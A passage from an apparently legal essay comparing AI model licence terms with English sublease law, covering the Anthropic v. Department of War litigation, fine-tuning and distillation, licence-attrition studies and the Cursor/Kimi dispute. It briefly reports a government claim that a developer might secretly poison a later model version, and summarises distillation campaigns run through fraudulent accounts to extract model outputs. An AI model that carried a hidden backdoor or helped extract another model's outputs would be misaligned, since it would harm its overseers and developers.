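Closing an account is also a blunt remedy, because if Dunmore cuts Appleby off because of Carrow, every other clinic that uses the app loses it too. To reduce this problem, OpenAI lets API customers attach a coded identifier to each of their users, so that OpenAI can act against one user without cutting off the customer.

### Who answers for the end user

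Developers usually hold the company with the account responsible for everyone who uses the model through it. Under OpenAI's business terms in 2025, a customer was responsible for all activity under its account, including people's use of products the customer had built. Anthropic's commercial terms that year allowed customers to offer Claude to their own users, required customers and users to follow the usage policy, and let Anthropic suspend access after a violation. Both companies also required customers to cover some third-party claims arising from misuse.

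Terms like these avoid the doubt about whether Open RAIL-M requires a licensee to make sure its users comply or only to impose the ban on them. If Carrow lets the app diagnose patients without supervision, Appleby is responsible to Dunmore, even if Appleby put the ban in its own terms and knew nothing about the breach. Similarly, Tate remains liable to Lund for what happens in the shop after subletting it. If Appleby had used Finch's account instead of opening its own, Finch would have been responsible for both Appleby and Carrow.

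Dunmore still has no contractual claim against Carrow unless Carrow accepted Dunmore's own terms or Carrow's contract with Appleby gives Dunmore a right to enforce the ban. But Dunmore has less need to sue Carrow than it would if it had published the weights. Appleby's business depends on its account with Dunmore, so Appleby has a strong reason to make Carrow stop. A company that has already downloaded a model does not face that pressure.

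A cloud company can add another link to the chain, as Amazon does with Bedrock, a service that offers models from several developers. In 2025, a business that wanted to use Claude there had to accept Anthropic's terms as well as Amazon's, and new users had to describe how they planned to use it. The business therefore had a contract with Anthropic even though it paid Amazon, much as a subtenant can have a direct covenant with the head landlord.

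But Amazon controlled the machines. It ran the models in accounts that their developers could not enter, gave them no access to customers' prompts, and used its own automated checks for abuse. Anthropic had the customer's promise but depended largely on Amazon to discover a breach. When a user needs even more secrecy, a developer may have no technical control.

### Anthropic, its platform partners and the Department of War

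The US Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, began using a special version of Claude in March 2025 through platforms run by Anthropic's partners. Defence contractors also built Claude into products and services they supplied to the government. Anthropic was thus at the top of a chain, with contractors in the middle and the Department at the bottom.

In her order, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the Department's platform partners had agreed to the usage policy for this work. Emil Michael, the Department's negotiator, referred to the terms of Anthropic's "existing contract with our Prime contractor". The Department's position on these platforms therefore resembled Carrow's, except that the Department knew the terms well. It also dealt with Anthropic directly on other matters. In July 2025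 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, and that autumn the two began to discuss putting Claude on the Department's own platform, GenAI.mil.

The policy for the Department's work was looser than the commercial one. By January 2026 it allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic believed that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake. It also believed that AI made new things possible in surveillance that existing law did not address.

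Judge Lin described this policy as "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not enforce it technologically and could not directly see how the Department used the model. Once a version of Claude was running on the Department's systems, Anthropic could not change it, shut it down or read the prompts. A safeguard gave each prompt a risk score, but it could not intervene, and Anthropic could not see the scores. The Department and outside cloud providers had to test any new version before it could replace the old one.

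Although Anthropic had never published Claude's weights, it had little more technical control over the end user in this chain than Dunmore has over someone who has downloaded its file. Anthropic still decided how to train the next version, and that power became central to the litigation.

### "Any lawful use"

During the talks about GenAI.mil, the Department told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions. It wanted a clause allowing the Department, its contractors and its subcontractors to use Claude "for all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth instructed officials to put an "any lawful use" provision in every contract under which the Department buys AI services.

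Such a provision works like a flow-down clause in reverse, because the buyer at the bottom sets a term that suppliers further up have to accommodate. Suppose a contractor has promised Anthropic that nobody will use Claude for mass surveillance. If it then promises the Department that Claude will be available for every lawful use, it may have to break one promise to keep the other. Tate would face the same conflict after telling Shaw that the shop could sell wine. To resolve it, the contractor would have to either persuade the developer to drop the restriction or find another developer.

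The provision also changes who decides which uses are acceptable. The Department must still obey statutes and the Constitution, but a developer that thinks the law has fallen behind the technology can no longer impose a stricter limit.

Anthropic agreed to remove most restrictions but kept the two bans. According to Michael, Anthropic suggested at a meeting in December 2025 that the Department could call for an exception in real time. Landlords often do something similar when they forbid a tenant to do something without their prior consent. A military commander has more reason than a tenant to object to waiting for an answer, and Michael later described the proposal as giving Anthropic an "approval role" in operations.

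On 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic until the afternoon of 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, which would exclude it from defence work. He also raised the possibility of making Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private production for national defence. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on 26 February.

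The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. In early March he formalised the designation under two statutes. The Department's chief information officer then ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days and told officials to pass the Department's prohibition down the chain by writing it into current and future contracts with defence companies.

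It was unclear how far down the chain that restriction reached. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, by the law firm Wiley, the Justice Department told the California court that one of the two designations would not apply to a project on which Anthropic was not a formal subcontractor. It said contractors could keep using Claude for other customers, and could use it under a general licence to write software for a national security system. On this account, the exclusion applied only where Anthropic had a formal place in the chain, much as a contract binds only its parties.

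### The California ruling

Anthropic sued in two courts because the two statutes required it. The California case concerned section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, which covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage, maliciously add functions to, or "otherwise subvert" a national security system. On 27 August 2026, Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims.

Judge Lin read section 3252 as aimed at covert acts such as hacking. Michael had argued that restrictive terms met the section's definition because they gave Anthropic an "operational veto". The judge replied that a supplier does not become a potential adversary by openly insisting on a contract term, however stubbornly. Anthropic had not tried to control operations beyond the usage policy.

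The government first warned, through Michael, that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation. When Anthropic gave evidence that it could not do this, the government argued instead that the company might secretly "poison" a later version. Judge Lin found no articulable basis for expecting this. Many software suppliers could attempt the same thing in an update, and the Department decided whether to install a new version of Claude.

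On free speech, Judge Lin held that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. The two bans had been in place for two years, during which the Department had given the company a high security clearance and praised its work. Officials first raised the idea of a supply chain risk after the dispute reached the press, and Michael's memorandum listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons for the designation. On 4 March, after the formal designation, Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal, which the judge thought hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

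Judge Lin also held that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before acting. The government conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's order forbidding military contractors to do any business with Anthropic. The ruling did not require the Department to keep using Claude, and Judge Lin accepted that it could choose another supplier and lawfully end its contracts.

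### The D.C. Circuit ruling

The other designation rested on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, under which challenges go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In April the court refused to suspend the exclusion while the case was pending. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against judicial interference in how the military obtained AI during an active conflict. On 25 September 2026 it upheld the exclusion by two votes to one.

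The 2018 Act defines supply chain risk more broadly than section 3252. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that the definition covers the risk that "any person", not only an adversary, may "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, gave both verbs their ordinary meanings, which do not require a bad motive, so Anthropic's good intentions were no defense. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) quotes the majority's definition of "deny" as "to decline to grant or allow".

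The majority's main factual point was that Anthropic decides through training what Claude will and will not do. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the court's observation that built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. Anthropic answered that it had no remote switch. But the Department would need new versions, and the court said the Department could not use AI systems "trapped in amber". The judges also thought Hegseth could make a clean break without examining each contractor's use of Claude.

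The majority found no link between the exclusion and Anthropic's speech. In an extract published in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), Judge Katsas pointed out that Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, and that the Department had kept expanding the relationship anyway. The Department acted only after the company refused a term the Department considered essential. "The nub of this dispute was contractual," he wrote. Bot Mutiny reports that the court held that urgency justified acting before giving notice, and that Anthropic had since had a fair chance to respond.

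Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, reading "manipulate" to cover only deliberate subversion by deceptive means because the Act lists it beside words such as "sabotage". She warned that, on the majority's reading, any company that replaced Anthropic would also have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. CCIA, a trade association that supported Anthropic in the case, likewise argues that the ruling treats open licence terms as hostile acts.

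The majority's reasoning is more convincing about training than about the usage policy. A developer that trains a model to refuse certain tasks controls how it functions. The two disputed bans did not work that way, since Judge Lin found that they existed only on paper. "Manipulate" must be read more broadly to cover a supplier that leaves the software unchanged and only holds its customer to a promise.

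The two courts disagree less about the meaning of the statutes than their results suggest, because the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. They do disagree about why the government acted. Judge Katsas's timeline explains why the Department did nothing about Anthropic's earlier campaigning, but not why Michael complained about the press in the memorandum that justified the designation. Judge Lin's account explains the complaint, but gives less weight to the fact that the deadline and the threat both concerned a contract term.

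On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case with all its judges. Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the full court to rehear the case because the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. When Morse's article appeared on 20 November, the petition was still pending and the exclusion under the 2018 Act remained in force.

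### Did the terms bind the Department?

Neither court decided whether the usage policy bound the Department as a remote user, and nobody had sued the Department for breaking it. A disagreement had arisen over one military operation abroad after an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's role in it. But Michael maintained that the contractor's terms clearly permitted that use, and Amodei told the Department that Anthropic had no objection. Both cases were about what the government may do to a supplier that refuses a term. If Anthropic wins the rehearing, the win will not make the two bans more enforceable against the Department.

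In practice, a downstream user may still take such terms seriously. The Department went to great lengths to remove two restrictions that Anthropic could neither monitor nor enforce technically, rather than ignore them on the ground that only its contractors had agreed to them. In his memorandum, Michael treated the restrictions as real constraints and complained that they limited the Department "beyond what is in the law". A large organisation may expect to keep to the terms on which it obtains software, or may depend on contractors that will.

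The Department could also write a standard term for a whole industry, threaten to compel the developer to supply it, and order other companies to stop buying from the developer. Carrow can do none of these, though it can look for another app. Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors had never raised its concerns. One developer's restriction will not prevent a use if the customer can buy a similar model without that restriction.

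Anthropic had some bargaining power of its own. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", and negotiations continued even after the designation. Anthropic could refuse to sell on the Department's terms, and it offered to help the Department move to another supplier, but it could not keep the Department as a customer and also keep the two bans.

### Procurement rules and commercial terms

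A developer might also worry that federal purchasing law cancels its terms automatically. For the most part it does not. The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for federal purchasing, has long told agencies to buy commercial software under the licence that the vendor customarily offers the public, provided that the licence is consistent with federal law and meets the government's needs. The military's supplement to the rulebook has contained a similar rule. (A hosted model is arguably a service, so rules written for software licences may not fit it exactly.)

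Federal officials may not commit money that Congress has not provided, so a standard clause in federal contracts makes open-ended promises to cover a vendor's losses unenforceable. A ban on autonomous weapons does not raise that problem, but an agency can decide that a restriction does not meet its needs and insist on different terms before it buys. The "any lawful use" policy takes this approach through contracts, so the Department needed Anthropic's agreement.

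In *CiyaSoft* (2018), a dispute about translation software, a military appeals board held that a customary licence could bind the Army even though officials had neither negotiated it nor seen it before the software arrived. However, CiyaSoft had sold directly to the Army, so the case did not involve a downstream user.

In *Bitmanagement v United States* (2021), a German company had supplied 3D graphics software to the US Navy through a reseller and had no written contract with the Navy. The Navy copied the program onto hundreds of thousands of computers. The Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit found that the dealings between the company and the Navy had created an implied licence to make copies, on condition that the Navy used a program to track how many people were using the software. The Navy had not tracked users properly, so it had infringed copyright. The company sought tens of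 millions of dollars and eventually received $154,400.

The closest case to a hosted model is *Avue Technologies v HHS* (2024). The Food and Drug Administration had subscribed to Avue's software through a reseller, and Avue accused it of breaking the end-user licence. A contract appeals board dismissed the claim because it thought the licence was not the kind of contract within its jurisdiction. The Federal Circuit held that alleging such a contract was enough for the board to hear the case, but left the board to decide whether the contract existed.

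These cases suggest that a commercial restriction can bind a federal agency at the end of a chain, but the vendor needs a contract or copyright it can enforce against the agency, as it would with a private user. A copyright owner can normally ask a court to stop an infringer, but a federal statute allows only a claim for money when the infringer is the US government or a contractor copying with its authorisation. Even a valid copyright in Claude's weights would not have allowed Anthropic to stop the military from running them.

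## Fine-tuned models, distilled models and outputs: when the restricted thing changes

Shaw occupies the same shop that Lund's headlease restricts, so there is no doubt that the alcohol ban still covers the shop. In an AI chain, almost every link raises the question of whether a restriction still covers what the next party has. Finch's fine-tuning has changed Dunmore's weights, another company could train a separate model on answers from Dunmore's model, and Carrow receives only answers.

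Many licences define "derivative" broadly enough to include some of these models and outputs. But the definition helps Dunmore only if Dunmore has a claim in contract or copyright against the person who has the new model or output.

| What the user has | Do licence terms commonly cover it? | Would copyright in Dunmore's weights cover it? | Whom could a contract bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unaltered copy | Yes | Yes | Anyone who accepted the terms |
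| A fine-tuned model | Yes | Probably | Anyone who accepted the terms |
| A model trained on outputs | Sometimes | Probably not | Whoever generated the outputs under the terms |
| Outputs alone | Some terms limit their use | No | Whoever generated the outputs under the terms |

### Unaltered copies

An exact copy is the closest parallel to the sublet shop, and every model licence covers it. The usual difficulty is that the terms get lost. Henderson and Lemley report that people regularly re-upload models with the licence changed or missing, and that one outside website let people use Stable Diffusion without showing them any terms. If a stranger re-uploads Dunmore's file with the label "MIT" and Appleby sees no other terms, Dunmore can rely only on copyright against Appleby.

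Many popular copies of models are slightly altered, often by quantising, which stores each weight less precisely to make the model smaller and cheaper to run. This changes most of the numbers in the file but leaves the model working in much the same way. A licence that covers modifications will cover a quantised version, and a court that accepted copyright in the original would probably treat the quantised version as a copy, just as it would a compressed photograph.

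### Fine-tuned models

Open RAIL-M expressly covers fine-tuned models, because it defines derivatives as including all modifications of the model and all works based on it. Its flow-down clause applies to derivatives as well as the original. Finch may add its own terms for its changes, but it must keep the use restrictions. Under Meta's Llama 3 licence, a company in Finch's position owns its modifications, while Meta keeps whatever it owns in the original. The company is a little like a tenant who builds an extension and is still bound by the alcohol ban in the rest of the shop.

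Open-source licences fit fine-tuning less well because their drafters had ordinary programs in mind. Apache 2.0, for example, defines a derivative work as one whose changes amount to an original work of authorship, and the changes made by an automated training run may not qualify. Chae and colleagues point out that programmers have a fairly settled idea of what it means to modify or link code, whereas a model's possible derivatives include fine-tuned versions, outputs and even systems that combine several models.

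If Dunmore did have copyright in its weights, fine-tuning would usually do little to weaken its claim. Finch starts with a complete copy of the file and typically makes small changes to it. Under English law, copying a substantial part of a work requires permission, and so does altering a computer program, because the altered version counts as an adaptation. If there is no copyright in the original weights, Finch's changes do not give Dunmore any.

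Finch could also publish its changes separately. A common method of fine-tuning produces an adapter, a small file that adjusts the original model when someone runs the two together. The adapter contains none of Dunmore's weights, so a copyright claim over it alone would be weak, although the contract's phrase "works based on" the model probably covers it. Appleby would still need Dunmore's weights to use the adapter. If it downloaded them from Dunmore's own page, it might have to accept the terms there.

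A fine-tuned model may also carry no record of its origin. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) found that 29.6% of the models on Hugging Face had a named base model. Some of the others were not built from another model, but a company checking a model's history cannot tell which.

A hosting site can sometimes act on the original terms even if the developer would struggle to enforce them in court. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) describes how Hugging Face removed models related to the Chinese leader Xi Jinping. Its staff justified one removal by citing section 4 of the underlying project's licence. Hugging Face could remove the model without proving that the uploader had a contract with the project's developers, because it controlled the page.

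### Models trained on another model's outputs

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. The new model may share no weights with the old one. It is more like a shop that a rival builds across the road after studying how Lund's shop works.

Some licences nevertheless treat the new model as a derivative. Open RAIL-M's definition includes a model made by transferring patterns from the original's output so that the new model performs similarly, and it gives training on synthetic data as an example. Google's older Gemma terms had almost the same definition. If Dunmore's licence used this wording, a company that distilled Dunmore's model would have to keep the ban on unsupervised diagnosis.

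Other developers forbid the training itself. In the terms that Henderson and Lemley collected, OpenAI bans using outputs to develop competing models, and Stability AI more broadly bans using them to create or improve any other foundational model. Meta's Llama 2 licence had a ban of this kind, but Meta dropped it with Llama 3.1 and instead required the new model's name to begin with "Llama".

Copyright gives these terms little support. A company that distils Dunmore's model copies the model's answers, not its weights, and Dunmore probably has no copyright in the answers. The new weights probably do not contain the answers, just as the weights in *Getty Images v Stability AI* did not contain the training photographs. On that reasoning, Dunmore would have no claim over the distilled weights even if it owned copyright in its own weights and answers, though it might have a claim over copies of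 the answers made during training.

That leaves the provider's contract with whoever queried the model. In the United States, copyright law may pre-empt a claim on such a contract, and Henderson and Lemley object on other grounds too. Trade secret law expressly permits reverse engineering, though it is unclear whether distillation counts as reverse engineering, and American courts disagree about whether a contract can forbid it. Breaking a public website's terms is not hacking under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, because the Supreme Court held in *Van Buren v United States* (2021) that people do not exceed their authorised access merely by using it for a forbidden purpose. Someone who gets in with a stolen password is much more exposed to liability under the Act.

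A model can be built from one model's weights and another's outputs. In 2023 Stanford researchers made Alpaca by fine-tuning Meta's Llama on answers from an OpenAI model. Meta's terms applied to the Llama weights, while OpenAI could at most complain about how the researchers had used its answers. DeepSeek similarly trained Llama and Qwen models on the outputs of its own R1. Chae and colleagues note that these distilled models are subject to both the MIT licence and the terms of their base models. A user of the Llama versions therefore still has to consider Meta's list of banned uses, even though DeepSeek chose a licence that bans none.

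### The distillation allegations of 2025 and 2026

In January 2025 OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it had seen evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It said this violated its terms of service and regional restrictions. In June Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting 28 million responses, according to Ofonagoro's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (2026).

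The US government took up the allegations in September. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026), a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, named six companies and dated the conduct to at least late 2024. The agencies described a grey market of "transfer stations", intermediaries that pass requests to American models while hiding their origin. They concluded that the companies had broken the developers' terms of use, and recommended countermeasures. In October, IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026) covered reports that DeepSeek and Moonshot had switched to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra after Anthropic tightened its safeguards.

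*Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, a Chinese industry researcher, who called the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and pointed out that distillation is common across the industry. Anthropic agrees that the technique is legitimate and says developers routinely distil their own models into cheaper versions, but it objects to companies using its model without permission. The number of exchanges is an imperfect measure of the harm because it does not show how much a rival model improved. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures do not quantify how much China's AI sector as a whole relies on distillation.

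If the allegations about accounts are true, privity may not be Anthropic's main problem. Someone who opens an account accepts the terms, and if they acted for a developer, a court may be able to treat the developer as a party. Anthropic would still have to prove who was behind each account and then enforce a judgment in another country.

Privity matters more for another method in Anthropic's September report. According to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), some of the accused developers bought transcripts of users' conversations from third-party resellers. Such a buyer may never have opened an account or agreed to anything. Anthropic would have to show that the reseller had promised not to sell the transcripts and that the buyer knowingly induced it to break that promise.

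Governments can face the same question of which models count as a model's descendants. In October 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security issued an order restricting DeepSeek and its models in federal civilian purchasing. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, thought it unclear how the order would apply to fine-tuned versions of DeepSeek's models or to models trained on their outputs.

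### Outputs alone

People who buy transcripts have only outputs, and Henderson and Lemley argue that the terms do not bind third parties who receive outputs. A contract binds the person who made it. If that person posts a model's answer online, a competitor can copy it and train on it without having agreed to anything. The American cases that came closest to enforcing covenants on software involved terms attached to a particular copy that passed from hand to hand. OpenAI attaches no comparable terms to ChatGPT's text and does not claim to own it.

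Henderson and Lemley give several examples of outputs reaching people outside the contract. Researchers publish large collections of answers from leading models. Workers paid to write or label training data sometimes have a chatbot do it, so the company paying them may unknowingly receive a model's outputs. Someone may also run a series of queries for a third party that wants to imitate the model. Henderson and Lemley think this person would probably not break the terms, because developers generally allow users to share outputs.

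Their last example depends on how the answers were collected. The OpenAI terms they quote also forbade people to extract output automatically, except as permitted through the API. Someone who used a program to collect millions of answers from the ChatGPT website would have broken that rule, whatever happened to the answers afterwards. But OpenAI's claim would be against the collector, who might be a student with no money, and OpenAI would find its loss hard to calculate.

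Most developers have also given up the rights they would need to pursue people who never agreed to their terms. OpenAI's terms assign to users any rights it has in their outputs. Under the Gemma terms, Google claims no rights in outputs, and the definition of derivatives expressly excludes them. Anthropic's 2024 consumer terms made the assignment "[s]ubject to your compliance" with the rest of the agreement, so Anthropic might keep any copyright in outputs generated for a user who broke the rules, though in the United States such a copyright probably does not exist. Section 9(3) of the British copyright statute could protect some computer-generated text, but the author might well be the user who arranged for its creation.

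Open RAIL-M takes a different approach. The licensor claims no rights in outputs, but the user is accountable for them and their "subsequent uses", and no use of them may contravene the licence. Read literally, this would make Appleby answerable to Dunmore if Carrow gave patients unchecked diagnoses from the app. It would not bind Carrow, nor a patient who posted a diagnosis online, nor a company that later trained a model on the post.

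### How many popular models carry restrictions

A restriction cannot bind downstream users if the developer never imposed it. Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026 and found an acceptable-use policy for 106 of them (21.2%). Permissive licences covered 61.4% of the models, including 223 under Apache 2.0, and another 15% had no explicit licence.

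The first figure depends partly on the decision to leave out Alibaba's unreferenced policy for Qwen. Qwen models made up 19.2% of the sample, so counting the policy would have nearly doubled the share to about 40%. Leaving it out makes sense for a study of what binds users, because a person who downloads a Qwen model under Apache 2.0 has no obvious reason to know that the policy exists.

Older counts cover all of Hugging Face and are difficult to compare. RAIL-type licences have the following shares:

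| Date | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | 0.54% of model repositories | *Moderating Model Marketplaces* |
| January 2024 | 24.0% of repositories with a licence | *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses* (2024) |
| 2025 | 12.1% of models | *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (2025) |

Much of the rise after 2022 came from Stable Diffusion and its many offshoots, which used the same type of licence. The apparent fall after January 2024 may partly result from counting models that have no licence.

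### How often terms disappear downstream

Restrictions also tend to weaken as people adapt models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) compared the licences of models on Hugging Face with those of the models they came from. When the licence changed, it usually changed from a restrictive or commercial one, such as the Gemma, Llama and OpenRAIL licences, to a permissive or copyleft one. (Copyleft licences, such as the GPL, require people to share modified versions on the same terms.) Few of the original licences would have allowed a fine-tuner to drop the use restrictions.

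In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) traced models into finished software. They collected licence information for 364,917 datasets and 1,627,519 models on Hugging Face, then searched GitHub, a website where programmers share code, for projects that used the more popular models. They kept the 136,375 projects whose code loaded a model rather than just mentioning it, and compared each project's licence with the model's.

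Of the 362,424 model-to-project links that could be compared, 35.5% broke the study's compatibility rules. Among models with AI-specific licences, the group that includes most use restrictions, only 0.4% of links led to a project that also had an AI-specific licence. Nearly all the rest led to permissively licensed projects, and these links made up 84.9% of the conflicts.

These figures probably overstate how often people discard restrictions. The study compared the licence on a project's own code with the model's licence, but a project can load a model without containing a copy of it. Suppose Appleby publishes its app's code under the MIT licence, and the code downloads Dunmore's weights from Dunmore's page when somebody runs it. Appleby has not relicensed the weights, and the person running the code may have to accept Dunmore's terms to get them. The results also depend heavily on which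 compatibility rules are applied. Under two older sets of rules, which made little or no allowance for AI-specific licences, only 1.1% and 3.2% of the same kind of link conflicted. The 0.4% figure is better evidence that someone who reads only a project's licence will rarely learn about the model's restrictions.

Jewitt and colleagues (2026) looked for licence text in 124,278 chains, each running from a dataset through a model to an application. Among 4,077 models labelled with a permissive licence, 95.8% did not include the full licence text. For the few that included both the full text and a copyright notice, the researchers checked 2,104 links from model to application. The application kept the notice in only 5.75% of them.

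This study concerned attribution, because the licences in its permissive sample ban no uses. It shares some of the earlier study's weakness, since an application that does not distribute the model may have no duty to reproduce the notice. Still, keeping a notice is about the easiest duty a licence can impose. If developers often leave out even the licence text, Dunmore cannot count on them to pass on a list of banned uses through several transfers.

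### Cursor and Kimi K2.5

A prominent dispute in 2026 was also about attribution. In March, Cursor, an American company that makes a programming tool, released a coding model called Composer 2. Users noticed references to Kimi, an open-weight model from Moonshot. Cursor confirmed that it had built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026).

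Moonshot had released Kimi K2.5 under a modified MIT licence. *Cursor’s Kimi K2.5 Disclosure Miss, Explained* describes an added rule that products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must prominently display the model's name. Cursor had announced annualised revenue of more than $1 billion the previous November, so the rule appeared to apply to it. The rule did not restrict what Cursor could do with the model.

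It is less clear whether Cursor broke the licence. According to deepakness in *Cursor dodged the huge bullet about Kimi K2.5*, several Moonshot employees posted that Cursor had not asked them for a licence, but the posts later disappeared. Moonshot's Kimi account then described Cursor's access, through the hosting company Fireworks AI, as part of an authorised commercial partnership. A separate agreement could have replaced the public terms. One of Cursor's founders nevertheless accepted that the company should have mentioned Kimi from the start.

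Cursor also stressed how much it had changed the model. Its vice-president Lee Robinson said only about a quarter of the computing behind the final version had gone into the base model. That may answer a charge of passing off someone else's work, but it is a weak answer to a licence that covers derivative works, because a model can still contain much of the original after a great deal of further training. If the public licence was Cursor's only permission, that training would not have removed the duty to give credit.

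Moonshot would have struggled to enforce that duty in an American court without a separate agreement, because it may have no copyright in the weights. Cursor nevertheless acknowledged Kimi within days, because users had found its name and asked about it. It can be much harder for outsiders to see how a model is used. A stray model name would not reveal, for example, that a clinic was letting a medical equivalent of Composer 2 diagnose patients unsupervised.

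## Ending the upstream grant, and other remedies

Lund cannot sue Shaw over the leaking roof. Shaw promised Lund nothing, and neither *Tulk v Moxhay* nor section 3(5) of the 1995 Act covers a duty to act. But Shaw's right to the shop depends on Tate's lease. If Lund can end that lease, Shaw may lose the shop, so Shaw still has a good reason to mend the roof.

### Forfeiting the headlease

Most commercial leases contain a forfeiture clause, which lets the landlord end the lease early if the tenant breaks a covenant. Simon Brown LJ set out how the end of a headlease affects subtenants in *Pennell v Payne* (1994), a Court of Appeal case. When a headlease runs out, or the landlord ends it by notice or forfeiture, any sublease automatically ends with it. But a sublease survives if the tenant surrenders the headlease, that is, gives it up early with the landlord's consent.

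The House of Lords explained this difference in 2000, in a case about farmland in County Durham. The owners wanted to sell the land with vacant possession, but a Mr Morgan was farming it as a subtenant. The owners were trustees for the children of one of the head tenants, so the two sides easily reached an understanding. The trustees would serve notice to quit and the head tenants would not contest it, purely to get rid of Morgan. The notice ended his subtenancy. In Estates Gazette's *Barrett and others v Morgan*, Lord Millett calls a subtenant's title "precarious" because it cannot outlast a headlease that ends according to its own terms, which were there before the subtenant arrived. A surrender needs a new agreement between landlord and tenant, and two people cannot agree away a third person's rights.

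Landlord and tenant cannot agree in advance that an underlease will survive if the headlease ends early. In *PW & Co v Milton Gate* (2003), a headlease could be ended early "subject to any permitted underleases". The Law Gazette reports that the court held those words could not preserve the underleases.

### Relief for the subtenant

Forfeiture is harsh, so the law gives tenants some protection. Under section 146 of the *Law of Property Act 1925*, Lund must first send Tate a notice that identifies the breach and, if Tate can put it right, requires Tate to do so. Lund can forfeit only if Tate fails to comply within a reasonable time. Tate's lease was granted for ten years and has more than three left, so under a 1938 statute on repairs Tate can also require Lund to get a court's permission before forfeiting over the roof.

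Section 146(4) gives Shaw a separate right to ask the court for a new lease directly from Lund. The court can grant one on any conditions it thinks fit, including conditions about rent, costs and compensation. Shaw cannot demand a longer term than the sublease had. No lease can exclude these rights.

A landlord cannot avoid the section by retaking the premises without going to court. Estates Gazette's *Billson and others v Residential Apartments Ltd* reports that the House of Lords let a tenant seek relief after the landlords had peaceably re-entered a London house. Subsection (4) uses the same words about a landlord who "is proceeding" to forfeit, so a subtenant should also be able to apply after a peaceable re-entry.

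A court would probably make repairing the roof a condition of Shaw's new lease. Shaw would then be Lund's direct tenant, and so would owe Lund the covenants in that lease. Lund would have used forfeiture to get the promise it failed to get when Tate sublet.

Relief can be expensive for the subtenant. In *London Diocesan Fund v Phithwa* (2005), reported in Estates Gazette as *Avonridge Property Co Ltd v Mashru and others*, Avonridge acquired a lease of seven small shops in Wealdstone, north-west London, which ran until 2067 at £16,700 a year. It sublet six of the shops for almost the whole term at a nominal rent, and the subtenants paid about £75,000 each upfront. Two months after acquiring the lease, Avonridge assigned it to a Mr Phithwa, who had no money and soon disappeared. Nobody paid the rent due to the head landlord, who began forfeiture proceedings.

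The subtenants had complied with their subleases and had never promised the head landlord any rent. To keep their shops, they still had to pay the arrears with interest and costs, and take new leases at £2,376 a year, or £2,441 in one case. Over the remaining term, the new rent comes to more than £150,000 a shop, about twice what each subtenant had already paid.

The subtenants sued Avonridge, which had promised in the subleases to pay the headlease rent, but only while it was their landlord. The House of Lords held by a majority that the 1995 Act allowed this limit. Lord Nicholls said that the deals had "the appearance of a scam", though he also thought that any competent conveyancer should have warned the subtenants. The head landlord got its rent from the subtenants, although they did not owe it any.

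### Whether a sublicence survives

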